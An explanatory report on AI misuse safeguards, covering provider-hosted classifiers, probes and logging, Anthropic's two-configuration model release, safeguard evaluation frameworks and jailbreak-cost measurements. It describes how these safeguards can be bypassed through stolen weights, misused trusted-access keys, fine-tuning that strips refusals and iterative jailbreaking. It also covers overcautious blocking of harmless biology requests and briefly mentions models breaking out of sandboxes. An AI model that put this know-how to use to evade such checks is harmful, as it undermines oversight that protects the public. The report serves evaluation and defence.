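# Testing and disclosing the limits of AI safeguards that depend on the provider hosting the model

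## Which safeguards depend on the provider running the model

A large language model produces text, including computer code and commands to other software, by running its input through a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware and train it further to change its behaviour. Companies release models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, but never get the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

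Developers try to protect both kinds against misuse, especially by people who want help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Some of the protections are built into the model's weights. The rest are provider-dependent safeguards: filters, records, identity checks and bans that work only while the provider, or a host bound by the provider's terms, controls access to the model.

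The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most capable models, sorts protective measures into five types. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, mostly by filtering the training data. Behavioural alignment trains the model to decline harmful requests. Detection and intervention uses automated systems that monitor requests and answers and can block them. Access control limits who can use each model and which features they can use. Supporting ecosystem measures help outsiders defend themselves, for instance by improving the screening of DNA orders.

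The Forum groups these measures by method, but they can also be grouped by where they operate. Capability limitation and behavioural alignment change the weights, so every copy of the weights includes them. Detection and access control operate outside the model and affect only the traffic that passes through them. Better DNA screening works the same whoever runs the model.

### One request through a hosted system

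Providers combine their layers of safeguards differently, so the order here is a composite. The provider first identifies the sender by a login or an API key, a secret string that the customer's software attaches to each request. The provider may know little about the customer, or it may have checked the customer's identity and purpose and granted trusted access, which loosens the safeguards for vetted users. In both cases, the check requires the provider to know something about the sender and control access to the model.

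The next safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller automated system that judges whether the request is harmful. One kind reads the text of the request. It can be a general language model instructed to look for harmful content, or a model trained for the purpose, such as Google's ShieldGemma or Meta's Llama Guard. Anyone who controls the path between user and model can install this kind, including a company that has downloaded an open-weight model.

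A probe is more closely tied to the server because it reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe takes the activations X from one layer in the middle of the model and computes a score σ(f(X) + b), where the function f and the constant b are set by training and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The model produces the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself.

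The researchers also combined the probe with a language model as a second judge. Requests that the probe scores at or below a lower cut-off pass, those at or above an upper cut-off count as harmful, and only the uncertain requests in between go to the language model. This combination had a lower error than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the running cost. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now used in Gemini, Google's public model, though they add that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

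Only the party that runs the model can read its activations, so a company that resells access and sees only text cannot run a probe on them. A probe built for one model also may not work on another, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version.

The request then reaches the model, which may decline it because of refusal training. This layer needs no server, records or knowledge of the user, so it can stay with the model when someone else runs it. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on harmful examples, sometimes only a few dozen, can rapidly undo it. Developers themselves make versions without the usual refusals for testing. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran many of its biological and chemical evaluations in 2026 on such a "helpful-only" version. Developers do not rely on refusal training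 alone even on their own servers, and Kramár and colleagues say they built monitors because it is not robust enough.

If the model answers, an output classifier can check the text as the model generates it and stop the response partway. This again requires control of the server. When a classifier is triggered, the provider may refuse outright or send the request to a less capable model as a fallback.

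The safeguards described so far act within seconds. The slower ones begin with logging, which means storing requests and answers. Automated systems, and sometimes people, can later review the logs for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company wants these logs for its strongest models because espionage and extortion campaigns may be detectable only when a classifier can examine many requests together. At Anthropic, a small set of approved reviewers carries out any human review, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter.

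A provider can ban a user after confirming misuse. The ban depends on identifying the user as much as on detecting the misuse, because it achieves little if the same person can open another account the next day. The Frontier Model Forum suggests identity checks strict enough to make it difficult to open multiple accounts.

The table below shows what each layer depends on. "Without stored data" means the provider still runs the model but keeps no ordinary record of requests and answers.

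| Layer | What it needs | Without stored data | After the weights leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Knowledge of who the user is; control of access | Still works | Lost |
| Input classifier that reads text | Control of the path between user and model | Still works | Lost, unless the new holder installs one |
| Probe | The running model's internal signals, hence control of the server | Still works | Lost, unless the new holder has the probe and runs it |
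| Refusal training | Nothing outside the weights | Still works | Travels with the weights, but further training can remove it |
| Output classifier | Control of the server while the model answers | Still works | Lost, unless the new holder installs one |
| Logging | Storage, and permission to store | Mostly lost; flagged material may remain | Lost to the original provider |
| Later review | Stored history; automated systems or people to examine it | Reduced to whatever material remains | Lost to the original provider |
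| Ban | Knowledge of who the user is; control of access | Still works, on thinner evidence | Lost |

The entries that begin "Lost, unless" depend on what the new holder chooses to do. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model may well put filters around it, but someone who wants the model for an attack has no reason to.

### One model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same weights. Fable 5 went on general sale with additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners that defend critical software. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had lifted Mythos 5's safeguards "in some areas", so the description by cloud provider AWS (2026),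 "the same model without those safety classifiers", is slightly too simple. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The company can therefore turn classifiers on or off by subject and by customer without changing the weights.

For cyber requests to Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a trained language model. The probe's and the model's verdicts together determine whether the request is blocked. Anthropic's own tests indicate how much depends on this screening. In one, models had to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4 per cent), and Claude Opus 4.8, the older model to which Fable 5 falls back, in 8.8 per cent. Anthropic published no separate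 cyber scores for Fable 5 because, it said, the model's classifiers fire consistently on such tests and leave it performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reports that the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on another test, ExploitBench, which uses 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that powers the Chrome browser. The flag came after an average of 27 turns (a turn is one step in the model's work on the task), so some of the work typically took place before it. The cyber evaluations that Anthropic charted at launch involved no attempt to evade the safeguards, so they show how the classifiers treat an undisguised request but don't measure how well the classifiers resist a determined attacker.

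Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barely differ outside the blocked subjects. More than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no fallback, and Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. The classifiers also produce false positives, meaning they block or flag harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, calling the launch settings "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic had set a wide safety margin, in which the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones pass.

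Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again presents Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with Mythos open to organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company judges that the general public should not have the model's full abilities in these fields, and it relies on classifiers and account checks to restrict access to them.

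### Four conditions that change the protection

Sometimes another company serves the model. Fable 5 is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. AWS alone sells it in two ways, through its own Bedrock service, which keeps customers' data within AWS, and through a platform that Anthropic operates. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company processes the data on Bedrock and on the version that Google manages, and keeps whatever the rules require it to retain. Anthropic, which designed the safeguards, then no longer automatically holds the records needed for later review.

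Protection also changes when the provider does not store requests and answers. Many business customers have this arrangement, called zero data retention. Anthropic withdrew the option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required 30 days' storage on every platform. On its own service, it enforces the rule by returning an error when an organisation without retention sends a request to Fable 5.

The rule has since loosened, though by less than CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, in a version from November 2026, keeps 30 days as the default and offers eligible customers a temporary exception for Fable models in their own internal applications. The exception affects only the slow layers, which depend on storing and reviewing data. The fast layers, real-time classifiers and enforcement, still apply to all traffic,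 and Anthropic may still keep flagged sessions for up to two years.

Anthropic intends the exception to lead to a system in which monitoring continues but customers can store the data on infrastructure they control. The Stack reports that the company had worked on this with more than 100 customers, and CX Today describes a comparable OpenAI project, Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without keeping prompts and answers. If such systems work as planned, later review will still require someone to run the monitoring, but the provider will no longer have to hold the history itself.

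Misuse of an account or key is a different problem because every safeguard may be working as designed. If an outsider obtains an ordinary Fable 5 customer's key, the classifiers still examine each request, and the outsider gets roughly the same access as any paying customer, under someone else's name. A Mythos 5 key in the wrong hands is far more serious because the account's looser safeguards come with it. The Frontier Model Forum recognises that vetted groups could become a route to less protected models. It suggests that developers require good security from these groups and watch for signs of misuse, such as access from unexpected places or unusual patterns of requests. It also concedes that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate for some vetted users who handle sensitive or classified material. The provider might therefore monitor these customers less closely, having already relaxed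 their filters.

Last, the weights may be published or stolen, and whoever holds a copy can then run the model without any of the provider-dependent safeguards. In its discussion of biological risk, Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state actor that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It adds that it does not currently believe such actors are prioritising the attempt. Unlike a failure of a hosted service, the loss would also be permanent. Anthropic suspended access to both models after their launch and later restored it, but a developer cannot suspend access to copies of the weights that others hold.

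### What this means for reading a test report

The flag rate of 407 in 410 describes Fable 5 with its classifiers switched on. It does not apply to a stolen copy of the weights, which would run without the classifiers, or to a Mythos 5 account with the cyber safeguards lifted. The 88.4 per cent on the Firefox test applies more widely because it measures what the weights can do without safeguards. A reader who knows only that both figures concern "Anthropic's new model" could misjudge its safety. Anthropic addresses this by stating throughout its system card which of the two forms it tested, and specifies that the cyber capability results come from Mythos 5 with safeguards off.

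The same safeguard can behave differently across a provider's products, so naming its type does not fully describe it. In Anthropic's apps, when a request to Fable 5 triggers a classifier, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The API blocks the request by default and gives a reason, but developers can choose to have it fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch chart, which showed Fable 5 making no progress on cyber tasks, came from a mode that blocks requests. An app user would have received whatever help Opus 4.8 would give.

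Results also become outdated as models and safeguards change. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55 per cent fewer blocks with version 5.2 than with 5.1, and that blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. That may be right, since a classifier can become more precise without letting more harm through, but the June figures cannot confirm it because they are for an earlier model and earlier filters, when blocked biology requests went to an older model.

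## Stating what a safeguard should stop, and under what conditions

A test of a safeguard produces a number, such as the flag rate of Fable 5's classifiers. Whether that number is good depends on what the developer wanted the safeguard to do. If a specialist gets past a company's filters after a month, that disproves a promise that nobody can get past them, but not a promise that they will hold off beginners. A company that has made no specific promise can describe the result as reassuring whether or not the specialist succeeds.

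According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments. If a company states in writing what its safeguard should stop and under what conditions, outsiders can check the company's results against that claim, even without a common standard.

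### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models and their safeguards, divides safeguard evaluation into five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It also offers developers a template of concrete questions, which *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* calls "lightweight". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the same steps for an imaginary developer, showing what each might look like on paper.

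The developer begins by stating its requirements for the safeguards. Most companies already have a usage policy, but a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks applies to users, so testing the product can't show that the rule has failed. The institute recommends rewriting it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper is concerned with novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks.

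The next step is a plan that lists the safeguards. The institute describes three kinds. System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep attackers away from the model altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the system safeguards are refusal training and classifiers, and the access safeguards are identity checks and bans. The developer maintains these by paying people who report jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get a model to give help its safeguards should block) and by updating its models every 24 hours. The institute's principles leave out security against theft of the model, so a developer could complete all five steps without saying what happens if someone steals the weights.

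The third step is to gather evidence and write it up. The evidence may come from red-teaming, in which people or programs working for the developer or an evaluator try to defeat the safeguards, or from running the safeguards on existing sets of requests. The institute wants third parties either to collect some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has collected. In the worked example, specialists write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards), and plots the requests each tester has got the model to fulfil against the hours they have spent.

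Bans would keep interrupting this exercise, so the developer tests them separately. When testers would have lost their accounts, the developer tells them and adds time to their scores. A second team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. Because the result is in hours, the developer can compare it with the time an attacker might be willing to spend.

The developer then plans how it will reassess the safeguards after release, since new jailbreaks can weaken them even if the system hasn't changed. Clymer and colleagues describe a red team that keeps working after launch and looks for new methods where attackers would, including on social media and black markets. The developer they describe allows itself one month to respond to a rising risk, a period they call arbitrary.

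Finally, the developer writes a justification for believing that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. Clymer and colleagues present theirs as a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated threshold. The institute sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise the justification, and in publishing a version without sensitive details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly summarises an internal safeguards report that the company's leadership used in deciding to launch the model, and leaves out details that could help attackers.

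The first step is the weak point in this procedure, because the developer chooses the requirement. A developer could promise very little, test the safeguard rigorously against that promise and pass. Publishing the requirement doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see how much the developer promised.

### What Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block

Anthropic has published perhaps the fullest statement of this kind. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it listed, in four categories, the uses that the model's cyber classifiers should and should not block.

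| Category | What puts a request here | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | It helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal or can contribute to very great harm | Writing or spreading malware; ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems; evading security software; removing stolen data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do it with permission, but the potential for harm is high | Penetration testing (trial break-ins); developing exploits; assessing the security of industrial or financial systems; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
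| Low-risk dual use | It tends to serve defence more than attack | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | It improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

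The boundary between the first two categories is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including evasion of security software, but says it prohibits them because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. In the high-risk dual-use category, a consultant hired to break into a bank's network and a criminal doing the same thing may send identical requests. Only the consultant is authorised, but the text of a request can't prove that, so Anthropic blocks both on Fable 5.

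Finding software flaws can fall into either the low-risk or the high-risk category, depending on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help fix a flaw that many available models could find, but wants to block searches for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. This boundary will move as competitors' models improve. A search classed as high-risk in July could become low-risk a year later without any change to Fable 5, so a tester who reuses old requests would need to sort them again.

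The activities these classifiers don't cover include cheating in games, automated scraping of websites, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, and fraud and scams that involve no malware or other cyber element. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of these and that it doesn't consider others harmful. It also excludes techniques that reveal the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself.

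A tester can use the list to interpret an answer that would otherwise be ambiguous. The classifiers have worked as Anthropic intended if Fable 5 helps someone debug a web server, and they have failed if it writes ransomware. Help with scanning a public website is harder to score, because Anthropic allows many such requests and deliberately blocks many others. The list describes intended behaviour at the time of publication, and Anthropic warns that the classifiers may change.

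### The safety margin and its price

The blocks in the low-risk category come from the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin exists because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, and users can sometimes trick them. A request must therefore look very clearly safe to pass. The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. A technique that moves the boundary slightly may unlock only requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution, not the material it most wants to protect.

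Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so more harmless requests were flagged. Anthropic then trained a new classifier in response to a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, and this classifier flagged even more routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because the alternative was to delay general access to the model by weeks or months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, though the same question later received a normal answer.

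*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, shows how much refusals can reduce a model's usefulness. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the evaluators counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56 per cent and it dropped from second place to 94th. Both scores are accurate, but the higher one better reflects what the model knows, while the lower one is closer to what a scientist would have got from Fable 5 itself.

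In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology margin. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules that separates blocked content from allowed content, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then built new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Because the training data comes from the rules, an ambiguity in them can lead the classifier to make errors.

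In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks, where the system switches to another model, fell by about 85 per cent. That drop doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is unsuitable for professional biology research.

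### How OpenAI and Google describe their scope

OpenAI defines the scope of Astra's cyber safeguards mainly by the attacks they should prevent. The safeguards must stop people from using the model to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to attack such systems from start to finish. OpenAI names three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely deployed system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences.

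OpenAI assesses the risk of a whole operation because someone could assemble an attack from steps that are each permissible, spread over several sessions or accounts. Its scenarios are better suited to such attacks than Anthropic's categories, but the categories are easier to apply to a single request and give an outsider more help in deciding whether the model should have given a particular answer.

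OpenAI's current biology safeguards address a novice trying to produce a known pathogen. The company expects such a person to need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer. It tests the safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. OpenAI has shown these scenarios to selected third parties but keeps them from the public because the details could be dangerous. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents most readers from checking what the scenarios leave out.

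The scope of OpenAI's safeguard also varies with the user. Its monitor blocks some dual-use help that the model's own training would allow, such as large-scale automated searches for software flaws by people outside OpenAI's trusted access programme. The boundary is stricter for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk and looser for vetted users.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has misuse capability levels for three fields of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; and harmful manipulation. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the same three fields and machine learning research, along with an exploratory approach to models that act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's misuse monitor for Astra covers only biological and chemical risk and cybersecurity.

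Google DeepMind publishes its evaluation results and mitigation plans in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. The names of the risk areas show which dangers the company is tracking, but an evaluator needs more detail to score a test, because "cyber" alone doesn't establish whether blocking a penetration tester is a success or a false positive.

### A model claim

Anthropic's list covers which requests to block but not how much effort the classifiers should withstand, and the rules on hosts and data storage are in other documents. A complete claim would bring all of these together. The one below is for Tern, an invented coding assistant that its developer runs on its own servers and also offers through Quay, an invented cloud company. The numbers are illustrative.

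> Tern's safeguards should stop people from using the model to turn unknown flaws in widely used software into working exploits. A person with a standard account, little experience of attacking software and less than $30,000 should need more than 80 hours to get usable help with more than five of 50 test requests written by outside specialists. The claim covers the Tern app and the Tern API on Tern's servers, and the API on Quay's cloud as long as Quay runs the same classifiers, but it excludes trusted-access accounts. It assumes that the host stores requests and answers for 30 days and that Tern's monitoring system examines them every day. The claim lapses if an outsider obtains the weights, if Tern replaces the model or loosens a classifier, if a host stops storing data, or if anyone demonstrates a way past the safeguards that takes 80 hours or less.

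Each part of the claim helps prevent test results that are accurate but misleading. Suppose Tern blocks 98 of 100 "malicious cyber requests", of which 90 asked for scam emails and ten asked for exploits. If both misses were exploit requests, Tern failed on a fifth of the requests that matter here. Naming the harm keeps success on the easy requests from obscuring failures on the hard ones.

OpenAI's figures for Astra show why the claim must specify which users it covers. With standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access for defenders, it completed 92 per cent. Quoting the first figure for Astra in general would badly mislead a reader worried about stolen Daybreak accounts.

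The attacker's skill also affects what a test can show. If specialists need more than 80 hours to get past Tern's filters, novices will probably need at least as long. But if a team of novices fails for 80 hours, that doesn't show that specialists would fail too.

If the claim didn't specify how much effort an attacker would need, Tern could announce that testers had found no way through, even if they had stopped after six hours. That result would support only a claim that the safeguard withstands about six hours of effort by testers of that skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes a minimal standard for safeguards from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in money. For each model and type of harm, it gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. When a search finds none, the leaderboard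 gives a statistical lower bound on the cost, which is more informative than reporting only that the search failed.

A result from the Tern app may not hold for the API, even when both use the same model. OpenAI's monitor for Astra, which looks for actions outside the user's instructions, covers ChatGPT and the coding product Codex but not the Chat Completions API. For some requests through another API, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. It looks for misbehaviour by the model and is separate from OpenAI's misuse filters, but any safeguard that depends on how a product handles conversations could have similar gaps. Results may not carry over between hosts either, since a test on Tern's servers can't establish whether Quay has switched the classifiers on.

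The storage condition matters most for attacks split across several innocent-looking requests. In a hypothetical test, Tern's reviewers stage ten such attacks, and the monitoring system catches nine by comparing requests made over three weeks. A customer with zero data retention might see that result and assume its own staff accounts have the same protection. But the system would have no stored history to compare for those accounts, so it might catch none of the attacks made through them.

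The lapse conditions need careful drafting because providers change their safeguards constantly. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer updates its models every 24 hours, so a claim that lapsed with every update would last at most a day. Tern's claim therefore remains valid after updates that only tighten a classifier. An update that loosens one, like Anthropic's August revision of its biology rules, would end the claim because the old classifier's test results don't carry over to the looser one. Tern could then renew the claim by repeating the 80-hour test. If the weights left the provider's control, no new test of the hosted service could restore the claim.

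## Measuring how hard the filters are to get past

Tern's claim combined two measures: how many requests a tester could get usable help with, and how many hours that took. Published tests of real safeguards mostly use five: the share of harmful requests the safeguard lets through, the share of harmless requests it blocks, the chance of success over repeated attempts, the range of requests a jailbreak works on, and the hours or money needed to find one. A safeguard can do well on one measure and badly on another.

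### The five measures

Testers measure the share of harmful requests that get past the filters by sending a set of such requests, grading the answers and dividing the number of harmful answers by the number of requests. When the requests contain jailbreaks, researchers usually call this share the attack success rate.

A filter's test results depend heavily on which requests the test includes. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test of harmful requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5, with its classifiers on, responded harmlessly to 96.94 per cent of them, and Mythos 5, without those classifiers, to 97.09 per cent. The rate was no higher with the classifiers on, probably because most of the requests concerned subjects the classifiers don't cover, such as planning violence.

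The share also doesn't show how useful the harmful answers were. For its leaderboard of jailbreak prices, FAR.AI counts an answer as harmful only if it complies with the request, stays on the subject and contains enough of the dangerous details on a prepared list. But it doesn't check whether those details are correct, so a confident but useless answer can count as a successful attack.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks. Testers need it because a filter could stop every harmful request simply by blocking everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* test pairs each of more than 1,000 expert-written harmful prompts with a harmless counterpart, and reports both a risk score and an over-refusal score.

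An average false positive rate can hide a subject in which the model is nearly unusable. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's overall score on the Vals AI test suite fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent when refusals counted as failures, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell sharply. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01 per cent of sensitive but harmless requests through the API, even though its classifiers blocked almost all biology at the time. That test drew its harmless requests from the same 16 policy areas as the harmful ones, and it may not have counted an answer from the fallback model as a refusal.

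Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests can affect many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is harmful.

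Success under repeated attempts matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts therefore has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

A success rate means little unless the tester also states the number of attempts behind it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised one of Nvidia's open-weight models 94.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent, each one worked about 17 per cent of the time. (These were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. They are a different problem from getting past misuse filters, but the arithmetic is the same.)

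Breadth is the range of harmful requests that one jailbreak works on. Testers call a broad jailbreak universal, but they set different thresholds. FAR.AI requires success on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in one field of risk. Anthropic uses the term for a jailbreak that works on most or all cyber tasks. For a bounty on GPT-5.5, OpenAI required a single prompt that succeeded on all five of its biology questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). "No universal jailbreak" is therefore a different claim in each case, and none of the three claims covers narrow jailbreaks, which may be enough for an attacker with one goal. A draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, instead grades breadth from zero to three.

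Defenders want to know whether an attacker would give up, and the hours and money spent finding a jailbreak are the closest measures of that. Both depend on who did the work and with what tools. They also measure only the effort of finding the jailbreak, which later attackers can skip. If the first attacker posts it online, others can use it with almost no time or money until the provider blocks it.

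### What a run of failures can show

Testers' attempts to get past a filter often all fail, but the number of attempts still puts an upper bound on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

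If testers fail to get past a filter in 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will probably get through. To lower the upper limit to 0.01 per cent, testers would need 30,000 failures in a row.

The 3/n bound assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real testing can violate these assumptions. For example, 300 slight variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason and provide little more evidence than a single attempt. The true bound is then higher than 3/n, and nobody can say by how much without knowing how similar the attempts were.

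Attackers can also learn from which requests a filter blocks and adjust the next one, so their chance of success rises. If the first attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success and each failure adds another 0.1 percentage points, an attacker has a 73 per cent chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, compared with 5 per cent if the chance stayed at 0.1 per cent. Anthropic saw this kind of learning when it gave government red-teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which they used to refine their attacks.

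Repeating a request can also matter less than the formula implies. A 1 per cent success rate might mean that one request in 100 always passes and the other 99 never do, in which case sending a blocked request again achieves nothing. FAR.AI tested repetition alone by sending each of its 360 harmful requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro for one each, and Fable 5 for none.

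### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The *AI Security Leaderboard* compares four companies' flagship models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5) under nearly identical conditions. FAR.AI ran the tests in the weeks starting June 29 and July 13, 2026. It reached each model through the provider's API, so the attacks had to get past the provider's filters as well as the model's refusal training.

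The test uses 360 harmful requests, called attacker goals, which FAR.AI generated with language models and then reviewed. They include 72 requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and the rest state a harmful purpose more openly. The experts agreed less often about the chemical and explosives requests, some of which have plausible legitimate uses.

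FAR.AI collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. They first tested each combination on eight requests in a field, then on 24, keeping only those that succeeded on at least half in each round. They tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters.

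| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Estimated cost of finding one in a given field, with quick screening | $102–206 | $307–581 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
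| The same cost without screening | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

The claim that two models "broke for under $300" comes from the third row, which divides what FAR.AI spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so the researchers also estimated the cost of finding the first. They multiplied the price of an attempt, the number of combinations an attacker would have to try, and the number of attempts per combination, with a correction for near-duplicates. They assumed the attacker would screen each combination on eight requests and test the promising ones on 103, the number needed to reliably tell a 75 per cent success rate from an 85 per cent one. By this estimate, jailbreaking Gemini 3.1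 Pro costs more than $300 in every field and nearly $600 in cyber, but the ranking of the models stays the same.

The two methods give different results for where Grok 4.5 is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, puts the cost in the cyber field at $24, lower than the overall average. The estimated cost of a first jailbreak in that field is $206, the highest of the four fields in which the search succeeded. Someone deciding which of Grok's filters to repair first would reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate they used.

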